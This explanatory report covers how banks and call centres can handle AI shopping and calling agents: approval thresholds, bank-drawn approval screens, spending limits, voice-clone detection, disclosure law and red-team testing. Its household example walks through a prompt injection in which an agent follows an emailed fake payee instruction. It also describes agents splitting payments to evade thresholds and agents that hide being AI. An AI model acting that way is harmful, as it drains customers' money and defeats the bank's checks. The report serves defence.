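On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB published principles for shopping by AI agents. The banks said that customers were keen on the technology but that common standards and safeguards for shoppers had not kept up with it, according to a Reuters story that The Express Tribune carried (2026). According to the banks, customers were unsure whether an agent would act in their interest. They feared that it might buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to fraud, and didn't know whom to turn to if that happened.

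The banks also warned that some agents ask for a customer's card details and type them straight into websites, which repeats the password problem at the checkout. They said other agents may steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protections. That is a fair concern, although the banks have a financial interest in it because they lose card fees when customers stop paying by card.

The banks' proposals would require disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction, more openness about how agents make decisions, and safeguards for customers' data. The banks also want consumers and merchants to be free to choose between services, and want different systems to work together. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) adds that they want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what she authorized, and what happened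 before and after payment.

AP2's mandates and receipts would supply much of that record, because they show what the agent was authorized to do and what happened. They don't include the conversation in which the customer gave her instructions, which an investigator would want in the Birmingham case. AP2 also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records or how to retrieve them.

Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, points out that financial technology and payment companies are already moving ahead while banks call for standards. Customers are more cautious. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* reports that one in ten consumers are willing to let an agent complete a purchase alone, so for most people an agent will have to ask before it pays.

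### When to ask the customer

Asking the customer costs her a little time, and it also uses up some of the attention she will need for the next request. Asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the payment is wrong, *d* is the share of wrong payments she would stop if asked, *L* is the loss after any recovery, and *c* is the cost of interrupting her. The figures here are invented. If an interruption costs 20p, 1 payment in 500 is wrong and she would stop half of those, the bank should ask about payments above £200.

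| Situation | Chance that the payment is wrong | Share she would stop | Ask above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical payment | 1 in 500 | Half | £200 |
| Company she has paid for years | 1 in 5,000 | Half | £2,000 |
| New payee | 1 in 50 | Half | £20 |
| Typical payment, customer no longer reading | 1 in 500 | A tenth | £1,000 |

A single threshold on the amount is therefore a poor rule. The agent should be more ready to ask about a £60 payment to a stranger than a £600 payment to the landlord. Changes to the registered phone number should always need approval because of what they make possible later, and so should any request to widen the agent's own permission. The last row shows that when the customer taps "approve" without reading, the check protects so little that it isn't worth doing on most payments, even though the payments are as risky as before.

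### What the screen shows, and who draws it

A useful approval screen for a payment might read: "Pay £1,850 to J. Harker Roofing. You have never paid this account before. Your agent asked for this at 14:20. We may not be able to get the money back." The name should come from the receiving bank's records where available, not from the agent. If the customer is approving a standing permission, the screen should show the worst case, such as "up to £120, to any seller, until Friday".

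The bank should generate the approval screen from the payment it is about to make. If the agent generates the screen, an error or manipulation can show the customer £18.50 when the payment instruction is for £1,850. AP2 forbids an AI model from running the approval screen, but it allows one company to fill every role, including running both the agent and the screen. A bank that relies on such a company is trusting it to describe its own agent's requests honestly.

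The agent's explanation can still help, as when it says that the roofer's invoice arrived on Tuesday, but it belongs in a separate box labeled as the agent's. The customer should then approve the payment with something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint for that payment or a button on a separate device.

### Approving without reading

The best measurements of how people handle agents' requests come from programming, where agents ask before they run commands or change files. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but it does mean they get little practice at refusing.

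In a user study, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012, *Android Permissions*) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions when installing a phone app. The list appeared at every installation, and usually nothing bad followed.

Asking for permission less often is the most promising remedy. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Anthropic put its agent in a sandbox, which restricts the files and internet addresses a program can reach. The agent no longer needed to ask about each step within those limits, which cut the number of prompts by 84% in the company's own use. A bank's list of known payees and its monthly cap can limit an agent's payments in the same way.

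Anthropic also tried having a second AI model judge requests in the user's place. In tests, it let through about 17% of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted. That may be better than a user who approves everything, but it is too high for large transfers.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code work with automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. A bank could support this habit by messaging customers after each payment and giving them a few hours to cancel it. Cancelling doesn't work for payments that arrive instantly.

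Programmers, unlike bank customers, can often undo what their agent did, but a bank has the same reason to ask for approval rarely. If it asks about every payment and 1 in 500 is wrong, the customer approves 499 good payments for each bad one she has to catch. If it asks only about new payees, where 1 in 50 is wrong, she approves 49, and each question is ten times as likely to be about a bad payment.

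### Why the limits must sit outside the agent

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions into text that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or an invoice. The agent's language model receives the owner's request and the attacker's text as one stream of words, so it may follow the attacker's instructions.

An agent under such an attack still has its genuine identity, its valid key and its owner's permission, so it would pass Visa's signature test. If a spending limit is written into the agent's instructions, the attacker's text can contradict it. A limit in the bank's own system applies regardless of what the agent has read. Approval is similarly vulnerable if the agent decides for itself when to ask its owner, because an attacker can persuade it not to ask.

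### One month with a household agent

Suppose a customer lets an agent handle household bills. She lists five payees, with their account numbers: the electricity, gas and water companies, a supermarket and her children's school. The bank applies these rules to every request:

- The agent may read balances and make payments, and nothing else.
- Its payments may not exceed £600 in a month, even with her approval.
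- Payments to accounts that aren't on the list need her approval in the bank's app.
- Payments above £150 to listed accounts also need her approval.

| Request, in order | Decision | Agent's total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the balance | Passes | £0 |
| Pay the electricity company £84 | Passes | £84 |
| Pay the supermarket £112 | Passes | £196 |
| Pay the school £165 for a trip | Needs approval; she approves | £361 |
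| Pay £130 to the gas company's "new account", from an email | Needs approval; she refuses | £361 |
| Pay a plumber £95 | Needs approval; she approves | £456 |
| Pay the electricity company £84 again, by mistake | Passes | £540 |
| Pay the supermarket £98 | Refused, because the total would be £638 | £540 |
| Pay the water company £41 | Passes | £581 |
| Change the registered phone number | Refused | £581 |

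Five requests pass, three need approval and two fail outright. The email about the gas company's account is a prompt injection, and the agent followed it. The bank compared the account number with the list, found no match and asked the customer, on a screen showing that she had never paid this account. It didn't have to detect the attack to do this.

The duplicate electricity payment went through because it broke no rule. Limits cap how much a mistake can cost but don't detect it. The duplicate then used up enough of the cap to block the supermarket order, which would otherwise have passed. A rule requiring a person to confirm a second identical payment within a month would catch this mistake, but would occasionally lead to an unnecessary question.

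The bank could close other gaps in the rules. An agent could avoid the £150 threshold, on its own or on a stranger's instructions, by paying the school £82.50 twice, so the threshold should apply to the total paid to each payee over several days. A calendar-month cap allows £600 on the last day of June and another £600 on the first of July, which a rolling 30-day limit would prevent. Payments to the supermarket also need a lower limit if it sells gift cards, because a thief could have the agent buy them and send him the codes.

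Even with these gaps, a hijacked agent could move at most £600 in a month without her approval, all of it to companies she chose. If the agent had had her password, it could have sent all the money in her account abroad and changed the phone number the bank held for her, so that the bank's call went to the thief.

### When the customer agrees and the institution does not

All of these schemes assume that the institution will allow agents. A customer may want to use an agent that the institution refuses, and courts have begun to consider whose permission counts.

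In the leading case, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that Comet falsely presented its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and that Perplexity continued after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity replied that an agent working on a user's instructions should have the same rights as the user, and accused Amazon of wanting shoppers to keep seeing its advertisements.

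In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found that Amazon was likely to win because Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Later that month, the federal appeals court suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's challenge. Neither ruling decided the case, because a preliminary injunction depends partly on who will probably win.

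The forecast had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same appeals court considered a company that entered Facebook accounts with the users' agreement. The judges held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the federal computer-fraud law, but that continuing after Facebook had sent a written demand to stop did. They compared the company to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can turn him away despite the friend's permission. A US bank that has written to an agent's maker demanding that it stop therefore probably has a stronger legal case than one that relies on a clause in its terms.

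The law is different where customers have a legal right of access. Under European Union payment rules, a customer can authorise a licensed company to read her account or start payments from it, and the bank must generally allow this. The company has to identify itself to the bank. US law gives customers a right to data about their own accounts, but no similar right to have another company make payments.

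The argument for letting a customer use an agent is that she could do the same things herself. Her bank doesn't choose her browser, and somebody who can't see a screen or use a keyboard may depend on software to act for her. Institutions also have commercial reasons to refuse agents, such as keeping idle deposits that an agent might move.

The case for letting the institution set limits on agents is that it runs the system, has to protect its other customers, and may have to pay when something goes wrong. The customer has agreed to the risk to her own money, but she can't agree on behalf of others. Who pays depends partly on how existing payment law applies to agents, the subject of a paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks. The institution can't set limits for software it can't identify, such as an agent that disguises itself as a person.

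Much of the disagreement is about agents that hide what they are. Signatures such as Visa's make it easy for an agent to identify itself, so operators can no longer reasonably cite inconvenience for hiding one, and security is no longer a good reason to refuse every agent. But an agent that identifies itself is also easier to block for commercial reasons, and customers would have little use for agents that were shut out for identifying themselves. A bank that requires agents to identify themselves should therefore publish its grounds for refusing them, and let in those that accept its limits.

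## Agents that telephone institutions

An agent that shops online can sign its requests, but nobody has built an equivalent for telephone calls. *Agentic AI bots aren't the enemy* (Tim Male, 2026) notes that the standards bodies working on agent identity have left out telephony. Male works for Reality Defender, which sells synthetic-speech detectors to call centres and is the source of most published figures on agents as callers.

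### From the menu to the clerk

The agent dials, reaches an automated menu, listens to the options and either speaks or presses keys. If it only presses keys, a spoof detector has no speech to score until a clerk picks up. The agent then waits in the queue, which takes it almost no effort. Brinsmead's *Who's Really Calling?*, also for Reality Defender, describes people in the queue giving up before the agents do when a centre opens at 9am and every agent dials at once.

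When the clerk asks security questions, the agent answers with details its owner has given it, such as a date of birth, a policy number and last month's statement. Regan, in *The Agentic AI Caller Problem Nobody's Talking About*, argues that programs that look for odd behaviour miss these agents, because they choose the right menu option first time and pass the security questions. A thief's agent with stolen records would pass them too. Even a real customer's agent may store the answers somewhere the bank wouldn't choose. Under Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, which govern an assistant that makes calls, one user's bots may share a cloud store of files, browser sessions and credentials.

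The rest of the call is an ordinary conversation in which the agent explains the request, answers unexpected questions and may bargain. Some products let the owner follow a live transcript and take over the call.

### Who is already calling

In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a program that booked restaurant tables by phone. After a backlash, it made Duplex identify itself, according to TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?*. In the US, Google now also calls local shops to ask about stock and discounts. Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* announced on 20 November 2026 that the company had built business calls into its Gemini assistant.

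Two products launched in autumn 2026 telephone businesses for their users. *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling* (Chen, 2026) describes Google's Call for Me, which works on Pixel 11 phones and calls from the owner's own number. It tells the business that it is an AI and is recording, and it hands the call to the owner for payments and health information. *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Grok Bot negotiates bills and calls from temporary numbers. A bank that relies on the caller's number would therefore recognise Google's agent and distrust Grok Bot, even if both had the same permission.

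There is less evidence of calls to banks. *Who's Really Calling?* (Scott, 2026), a sponsored post, reports that a large US bank had received its first call from a personal agent, which was trying to settle a debt. Mills did not say how many agents had contacted US banks' call centres. The agents that Male describes calling health insurers mostly work for clinics, not patients. They check whether a policy covers a treatment, ask about claims and chase approvals.

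Male puts agents at 3–5% of incoming calls across Reality Defender's customers. Brinsmead gives 15–20% at peak times for some call centres that serve other businesses. Reality Defender's *Hear the synthetic signal before access or money moves* reports about 960 synthetic-voice calls among 1.7 million at a global bank in 2024, or 56 in 100,000, which is less than a fiftieth of Male's lowest figure. Calls by agents have probably grown since then, and clinics ring insurers more than consumers' agents ring banks, but companies that buy a detector may also get more of these calls than others. The bank's count covers synthetic voices, not crimes: Reality Defender's *Financial Services* page describes its findings at one bank as "synthetic speech, not confirmed fraud".

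### What a detector at the door gets wrong

Suppose a bank refuses every caller whose voice its detector scores as synthetic, and the detector is right 94.5% of the time on every kind of caller. Out of 100,000 calls, 3,000 come from agents authorised by their owners, the low end of Male's range. The earlier rough estimate adds 40 machine-voice frauds and about 165 frauds by human callers, which is close to Pindrop's rate for 2024.

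| Caller | Calls | Refused | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine customers speaking for themselves | 96,795 | 5,324 | 91,471 |
| Authorised agents | 3,000 | 2,835 | 165 |
| Criminals using a synthetic voice | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Criminals using their own voice | 165 | 9 | 156 |

The bank stops 47 frauds and misses 158, and it turns away about 8,160 honest callers. If each wrong refusal costs $5 in staff time, the bank pays about $870 for every fraud it stops. A better detector wouldn't fix this, because even a perfect one would refuse all 3,000 agents and admit all 165 human impostors.

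Customers also lose time when institutions refuse their agents. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, a woman said that having an agent book an appointment with her electricity company saved her several calls and about 40 minutes. If each refusal loses a customer that much time, 2,835 refusals use up about 1,900 hours.

Male similarly calculates that if 2% of calls come from agents and a detector wrongly flags 3% of people, 6 in 10 flagged calls come from people. The other 4 in 10 come from agents, but Male also says that most AI callers are legitimate, so refusing them would mostly turn away customers' assistants. He concludes that a call centre shouldn't refuse callers automatically until its detector wrongly flags only about 1 person in 1,000.

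Few detectors are likely to reach that on real lines. Male cites an experiment in which a detector with an equal error rate below 5% in the laboratory had a miss rate of 23.7% over real handsets and networks. Buyers can't easily compare products either. Biometric Update's *The agentic caller always rings at scale* quotes a report on face checks by the research firm Gartner, which warns that nobody can assess or compare vendors' claims about their deepfake detectors.

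### Callers who need a synthetic voice

Some customers can speak on the telephone only through a machine. A speech-generating device reads out what its user types or selects, sometimes by eye movement. People who expect to lose their speech can "bank" their voice by recording it beforehand so that software can copy it. Apple added such a feature, Personal Voice, to the iPhone in 2023. The man with motor neurone disease in King's example speaks with a banked voice.

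The door policy treats customers who use a device far worse than its average error rate suggests. At an error rate of 5.5%, someone with an ordinary voice who calls ten times a year is refused about once every two years, while someone who uses a device is refused on nine of those ten calls every year. Spoken challenges would shut out device users too.

Refusing to deal with an agent causes more difficulty for customers who cannot easily speak on the phone than for others. A person who types by eye movement may manage 10 to 20 words a minute, compared with about 150 in conversation, so explaining the problem to a second clerk can take a quarter of an hour. Visiting a branch may require a carer and special transport. Some will give their security details to a relative who can make the call, which makes the account less safe.

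Institutions already accept a stranger's voice on calls made through a telephone relay service, in which an operator speaks for a customer who is deaf or has a speech impairment. US disability rules require businesses to answer these calls as they answer others. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers. A bank can note on the account that the customer speaks through a device, give them longer to answer and confirm sensitive requests in the app. The note shouldn't relax any check, because a thief with a cloned voice would then claim to use a device.

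### Three ways to treat a synthetic caller

Regan, whose firm sells voice detection, argues that call centres should screen for synthetic voices before callers join the queue, because an agent takes as much of a clerk's time as a person does. He says a detector should score the voice within half a second and keep synthetic callers away from staff. The centre could then send the call to an automated service, flag it or end it. Daon, which also sells voice detection, argues that only this technology can stop automated attacks at this scale without human review.

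By November 2026, Reality Defender had changed its emphasis. Male wrote that it was awkward for a detection company to admit that most AI callers are legitimate, and advised centres to route them rather than refuse them. His advice still requires a detector, but it is more credible because it runs against the company's simplest sales pitch. Regan's concern about staff time remains reasonable, but it does not justify his view that an agent's call is not a legitimate service request. If the customer wanted the bill corrected, the call is about as legitimate as if she had made it herself.

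Brinsmead divides agents into malicious ones, "parasitic" ones that use a company's phone lines to train other firms' models, and "shadow" agents that customers have authorised. She objects to shadow agents partly because they look for better rates and so reduce margins. That is a commercial objection, and a bank shouldn't present acting on it as a security measure.

A second policy admits agents that declare themselves and can show permission. According to Brinsmead, one of Reality Defender's customers already does something close to this. It plays synthetic callers a recording that says it doesn't do business with AI agents, then admits approved agents one by one. A declaration alone is weak evidence, because a criminal's agent will not make one. Goldstein and Sattar mention a more technical version, in which makers of legitimate speech generators embed an inaudible watermark. A voice that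 scores as synthetic but has no watermark would then be more suspicious, provided the watermark survives the telephone line.

When an agent telephones a bank, it helps if the agent can prove what the account holder has allowed it to do. Until there is a standard for signed calls, the bank could let the account holder create a short reference in its app, linked to a stored mandate that lists what the agent may do. The agent would read out the reference, and the clerk would use it to look up the mandate. A thief who overheard the reference could do only what the mandate allows.

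The third policy sends agents to a digital route. Male observes that when agents keep asking the same few questions, a company can see which online service it has failed to build. Agents that ask about claims for clinics could query the insurer's computer directly, with their own credentials and limits. The read-only access that US banks are opening up is a limited version of this. Male adds that the automated route should be faster than the human queue, because otherwise sending agents there amounts to refusing them.

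The policies treat the same callers differently:

| Caller | Screen out synthetic voices | Admit agents with permission | Separate digital route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised agent, routine request | Refused | Served by a clerk | Served without a clerk, if the route covers the request |
| Customer using a speech device | Refused | Served, if staff don't demand an agent's reference | Served, if there is an easy way back to a person |
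| Criminal with a clone | Usually refused | Treated like any other undeclared caller | Stays on the telephone and speaks to a clerk |
| Relative posing as the customer | Served | Served | Served |

Only screening stops any voice clones, and none of the policies stops the relative. The bank has to stop both when they make a dangerous request. If callers ask for a new payee, a new phone number or a large transfer in 1 call in 50, calling back on all 2,000 of those calls at $3 each costs $6,000. In the earlier example, refusing honest callers at the start of the call cost about $41,000, and that policy stopped almost no human impostors.

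With callbacks in place, the choice between the other two policies is mainly about staff time. At $1 a minute, spending five minutes on each of the 3,000 agent calls costs $15,000. Much of this isn't extra, because the owners would otherwise have called themselves, but agents may call more often, such as every day to ask about a claim. A digital route that handled four in five of these calls would save $12,000 and shorten the queue for other callers. Clerks would still need a procedure for the remaining agents, so most institutions will want both policies.

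Before using a detector, a call centre can identify some automated callers simply by asking. The menu could say "if you are an automated assistant, press 7", and honest agents would have a reason to comply if that route were quicker. A detector could then suggest the same route to other callers it flags as automated, as long as anyone can leave it. From 1 January 2027, Californians will have a right to speak to a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of asking, or by appointment within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). Californians whom a detector has misjudged could use that right to reach a person.

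### What callers have to disclose

Lawmakers mostly wrote disclosure rules for companies that use AI on consumers. A consumer who uses AI on a company often falls outside them.

In the US, the main statute is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that this includes AI-generated voices, so callers generally need consent before using one to call a mobile or home phone. The restriction mostly doesn't apply to ordinary business lines. It does cover services for which the called party pays, and companies pay for calls to their toll-free numbers, but a bank that publishes a number for customers would find it hard to argue that it hadn't invited them to call. Courts may also read the act differently from the FCC, since the Supreme Court decided in 2025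 that they don't have to follow the agency's interpretation.

FCC rules also require an artificial-voice message to begin by identifying whoever is responsible for the call. An agent can comply by giving that name without mentioning that it is an AI. In August 2024, the FCC issued a non-binding proposal to require disclosure of AI in outbound calls, with an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use the technology to talk on the telephone.

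| Rule | What it requires | Does it cover a consumer's agent ringing a business? |
|---|---|---|
| US telephone act, with the FCC's 2024 ruling | Consent to artificial-voice calls to mobiles and homes; the caller's identity at the start | Consent: mostly no. Identity: probably yes |
| California's bot law, in force since 2019 | No hiding that a bot is a bot, online, to make a sale or sway a vote | No, because it concerns online communication |
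| Utah's AI law of 2024, as amended | A business must admit that it is using generative AI if a consumer clearly asks | No, because the duty falls on the seller |
| Maine's chatbot law of 2025 | A business must not let a chatbot pass as human with consumers | No, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Makers must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | Yes, once a person answers |

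The EU duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. It falls on the company that provides the agent. The customer who uses the agent has no matching duty, because the act's rules for users of AI exclude personal, non-professional use. If only an automated menu answers, there is no person to inform. A speech-generating device that reads out its user's own words probably isn't covered, since the clerk is dealing with a human. Article 50 also requires makers of speech generators to mark their output as synthetic in a machine-readable form, with extra time for systems already on the market.

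In the US, whether a consumer's agent discloses that it is automated depends largely on its maker. Under Cursor's terms, Grok Bot must identify itself as a virtual assistant, and users may not switch this off. The terms also make the user the legal caller, responsible for obeying robocall and recording laws. The recording laws are a burden because some states, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to consent to its recording, and a consumer who asks an agent to call an insurer is unlikely to check which state the clerk is in.

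### One call, from the fee to the phone number

Suppose a customer asks her agent to dispute a $35 overdraft fee, and her bank offers references of the kind described above. She uses her fingerprint to create one that lets an agent ask about fees and dispute them, up to $50, until Friday.

1. The agent dials from a temporary number, tells the menu that it is an automated assistant and gets through to a clerk. The detector also scores the voice as synthetic, which tells the bank nothing new.
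2. The clerk asks whom the agent is calling for, what it wants and what the reference is. The system checks that the reference belongs to that account, that she created it on a device she had used before, and that it is still valid. It then shows the clerk what the agent may do.
3. The agent explains that the bank charged the fee on 3 November, although her salary had arrived that morning. The clerk asks for the date, the amount and the reason, and compares them with the statement. The clerk doesn't read out her balance or other payments, because the permission doesn't cover them and a caller may be collecting answers for a later call.
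4. The clerk refunds the $35 to the account that paid it, and the app tells her. If the call was a fraud, the damage is a refund that she hadn't asked for.
5. The agent now says that she has a new phone and asks the clerk to change the registered number. The clerk asks for the new number and whether she still has the old phone, then explains that the bank will check with her directly. The request stops here. The old number stays on the account, and the clerk has no way to override this.
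6. The agent offers her date of birth. It then offers to put her on the line, and a woman's voice says that she approves. The clerk politely repeats the same answer, because the voice has come over the caller's own line and a clone would sound the same.
7. The bank sends a request to the app on her existing phone. It shows both numbers and the time of the call, and she can approve it only with her fingerprint. If she approves, the bank changes the number, notifies both numbers and holds large transfers for a few days. If she refuses, the bank cancels the reference and reviews everything the agent has done. If she doesn't answer within two days, the request lapses.

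When an agent calls to change a customer's contact details, the clerk can't reliably tell why. The customer may have mentioned a new phone, or the agent may have read an email in which a stranger told it to update her details. The clerk doesn't have to work this out, because the customer knows and can confirm or reject the change through her old phone. If she has lost that phone, she needs a branch visit or another check that doesn't depend on it.

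A fraudulent change of number causes an expected loss of $10,000, by the earlier estimate. Even if the bank confirmed each request with a $3 callback, the extra step would pay for itself if more than 3 in 10,000 requests were fraudulent.

Other callers could make the same two requests:

| Caller | Fee dispute | Change of number |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that hides what it is but knows the security answers | Goes ahead, with the refund paid to the account | Waits for the customer |
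| Customer using a speech device | Goes ahead on her own answers, with no agent's reference | Waits, and she approves it in the app |
| Criminal with a clone and stolen answers | May go ahead, and the refund reaches the customer | Waits, and she refuses |
| Relative who knows the answers | May go ahead, and the refund reaches the customer | Waits, and she refuses |

The clerk never has to decide whether the voice is synthetic, so a mistake about it can't hand over the account.

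An agent could still call fifty times to try to reach a careless clerk, at almost no cost to whoever sent it. The bank should therefore attach the blocked request to the account, where the next clerk will see it, and limit how often a caller can try again. It should also send the account holder a single message about the attempts instead of an approval request for each one.

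## Testing the arrangement and dealing with its mistakes

The callback rule for new phone numbers protects an account only if clerks follow it when a fluent caller presses them to make an exception. A bank can test this by having people try to get past the rule. It should test its detector, its limits on agents and its approval screens the same way, both separately and together.

### Trying to get past all the checks at once

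Checks can fail together for reasons that don't show up when each is tested separately. Detectors and listeners miss some of the same clips, and Sun and colleagues note that studies disagree about how many, so a bank has to measure the overlap on its own calls. One check can also weaken another. A clerk who feels sure of the customer's voice may skip the callback, or dial the number the caller suggests.

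The bank mixes test calls and test requests into ordinary work:

1. Volunteers agree in writing to let the bank clone their voices for a fixed period. The bank opens accounts for them that look ordinary but hold its own money.
2. It tells staff that tests will come, but not when, and promises not to discipline anybody over the results.
3. Testers ring over the public telephone network with clones from generators that anyone can buy, and ask for particular actions, such as a new payee. Others ring as honest customers, some with a speech device or an authorised agent, so that a clerk who refuses everybody also does badly.
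4. Test agents send online requests. Some stay within their mandate, while others exceed the limit, use a copied key or follow instructions planted in an email.
5. Every check runs on every test, even after one has caught it, because otherwise the later checks go unmeasured. Clerks record their own opinion before they see the detector's score.
6. The system logs each check's result and the final decision, and diverts any payment to the bank's own account. The clerk learns the answer when the call ends.

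Suppose the bank makes 300 test calls with cloned voices, all asking for a new registered phone number. The results here are invented:

| Detector | Clerk's ear | Callback | Test calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught it | Caught it | Caught it | 174 |
| Caught it | Missed it | Caught it | 96 |
| Missed it | Caught it | Caught it | 6 |
| Missed it | Missed it | Caught it | 18 |
| Missed it | Missed it | Missed it | 6 |

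The detector missed 10% of the spoofed calls, the clerks missed 40% and the callback missed 2%. If those errors were independent, 0.08% of spoofed calls would get past all three checks, or about 0.24 calls in 300. Six did, which is 25 times as many. A likely explanation is that clerks who believed the voice, and had seen the detector pass it, didn't call back. Testing the callback separately, with a supervisor telling clerks to ring the number on file, would not have revealed this problem.

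The table also shows that 24 spoofs would have succeeded without the callback. Six would still have succeeded without the detector, so the detector added nothing for this action. Clerks under pressure may learn to record callbacks they never made, so the bank could enforce the callback in its software and then run the test again.

### How many tests are enough

If a share *p* of spoofs gets through, the chance that *n* independent test spoofs all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1% and 300 tests, that chance is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A bank that sees no false acceptances in 300 tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below about 0.1%, it needs 3,000 tests with no false acceptances. In general, when no test spoof gets through, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

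To support the same 1%, the bank needs more tests for each spoof that gets through, about 475 if one does and about 630 if two do. The six acceptances in the invented test are 2% of the calls, but they are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.9%.

Many institutions will make only a few test calls a month. The next table shows how likely they are to notice a problem, which happens when at least one test spoof gets through.

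| True share of spoofs accepted | 10 tests | 120 tests | 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 20% | 89% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 5% | 40% | 99.8% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 10% | 70% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 26% |

Ten calls a month will reveal a collapse, such as a new generator that gets past every check half the time or a branch that has stopped calling back, but they can't show that the arrangement is good. After a month without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, and after a year without one, about 2.5%. Reaching 3,000 calls would take 25 years, by which time the early results would describe equipment no longer in use.

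These figures hold only if the tests are independent, and test calls often aren't. If 30 clerks take 10 test calls each, a careless clerk may fail several of them for the same reason. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of calls per clerk and *r* is the correlation between one clerk's results. With *r* at 0.2, the 300 calls provide about as much information as 107 independent ones, and a result with no failures supports only a failure rate below about 2.8%. Making every call with the same generator causes the same problem.

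At the earlier $1 a minute, 3,000 five-minute live calls take $15,000 of clerks' time, which a large bank can afford and a small credit union probably can't. A cheaper method is to run 3,000 cloned recordings through the detector overnight and make live calls with only the ones it misses. If it misses 300, and none of those gets past the clerks and the callback, the bank can put the combined rate at about 10% of 1%, or 0.1%. This also tests the clerks on the calls that would depend on them.

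### Why reviewers miss what they rarely see

Tests also change the clerks' work by making spoofs less rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for target objects, as a laboratory version of baggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. In a later experiment, newly trained US airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare.

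The effect also occurs with email. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people 300 emails to process, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Sawyer and Hancock point out that a better filter therefore makes people worse at catching the attacks that get through. On the rough estimate of 40 machine-voice frauds in 100,000 calls, a detector that removed 94.5% of them would leave the clerks about 2 in 100,000, a far lower rate than in any of these experiments. None of the experiments used voices, so the size of the effect on the telephone is unknown, but there is little reason to expect clerks to be immune to it.

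People seem to miss rare targets because they become less willing to report them. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people who rarely met a target could distinguish it as well as before but demanded more evidence before reporting one. Several remedies failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and immediate feedback worked. People then kept the better habit through a stretch with few targets and no feedback. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that many misses were hasty responses, which people caught when they could correct them. A clerk should likewise be able to stop a request after hanging up.

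Airports already test screeners with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. But planting tests in a call centre can't make spoofs common enough for clerks to catch them reliably. At 1 test in 100 calls, each clerk would get 120 tests a year, and a hundred clerks would spend about $60,000 worth of time on them. The searchers in the 2005 experiment still missed 30% of targets at that rate.

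Simulated phishing, in which a company sends its own staff fake attack emails, also teaches less than its sellers suggest. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that the training page shown after a mistake did not make people more resistant, and may have made them less so. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Grant Ho and colleagues, 2025), training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7% across ten campaigns among more than 19,500 staff of a US hospital system. But the 2022 study also found that employees who reported suspicious emails could quickly detect new attacks for everyone else, which is a good argument for giving clerks a button to report an odd call.

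Planted calls are therefore useful mainly for measuring how well the arrangement works and checking that clerks follow the procedure. Short sessions with the practice clips described earlier are probably a better way to train clerks' ears. Clerks who become more suspicious will also suspect more genuine customers, so a suspicion should lead to nothing more than a callback.

### What to watch between tests

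The bank needs a rule for when results on the fixed set of test recordings described earlier should trigger an investigation. Suppose it plays 200 recordings from newly released generators each month and expects the detector to miss 5.5% of them, which is 11. Chance alone will move that number by about 3 either way, so 18 or more misses is a reason to investigate. If a new generator gets 15% of its spoofs through, the bank should see about 30 misses.

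Agreement between clerks and the detector is easy to misread. If the detector flags 5.5% of calls, a clerk who never suspects anyone will agree with it about 94.5% of the time. The bank should measure agreement only on flagged calls, using what the clerk wrote before seeing the flag. Agreement on those calls should be low, because most flags are false alarms. In the earlier example of 100 spoofs in 100,000 calls, a perfect clerk would agree with fewer than 2 flags in 100. If clerks start to confirm most flags, they are probably copying the detector.

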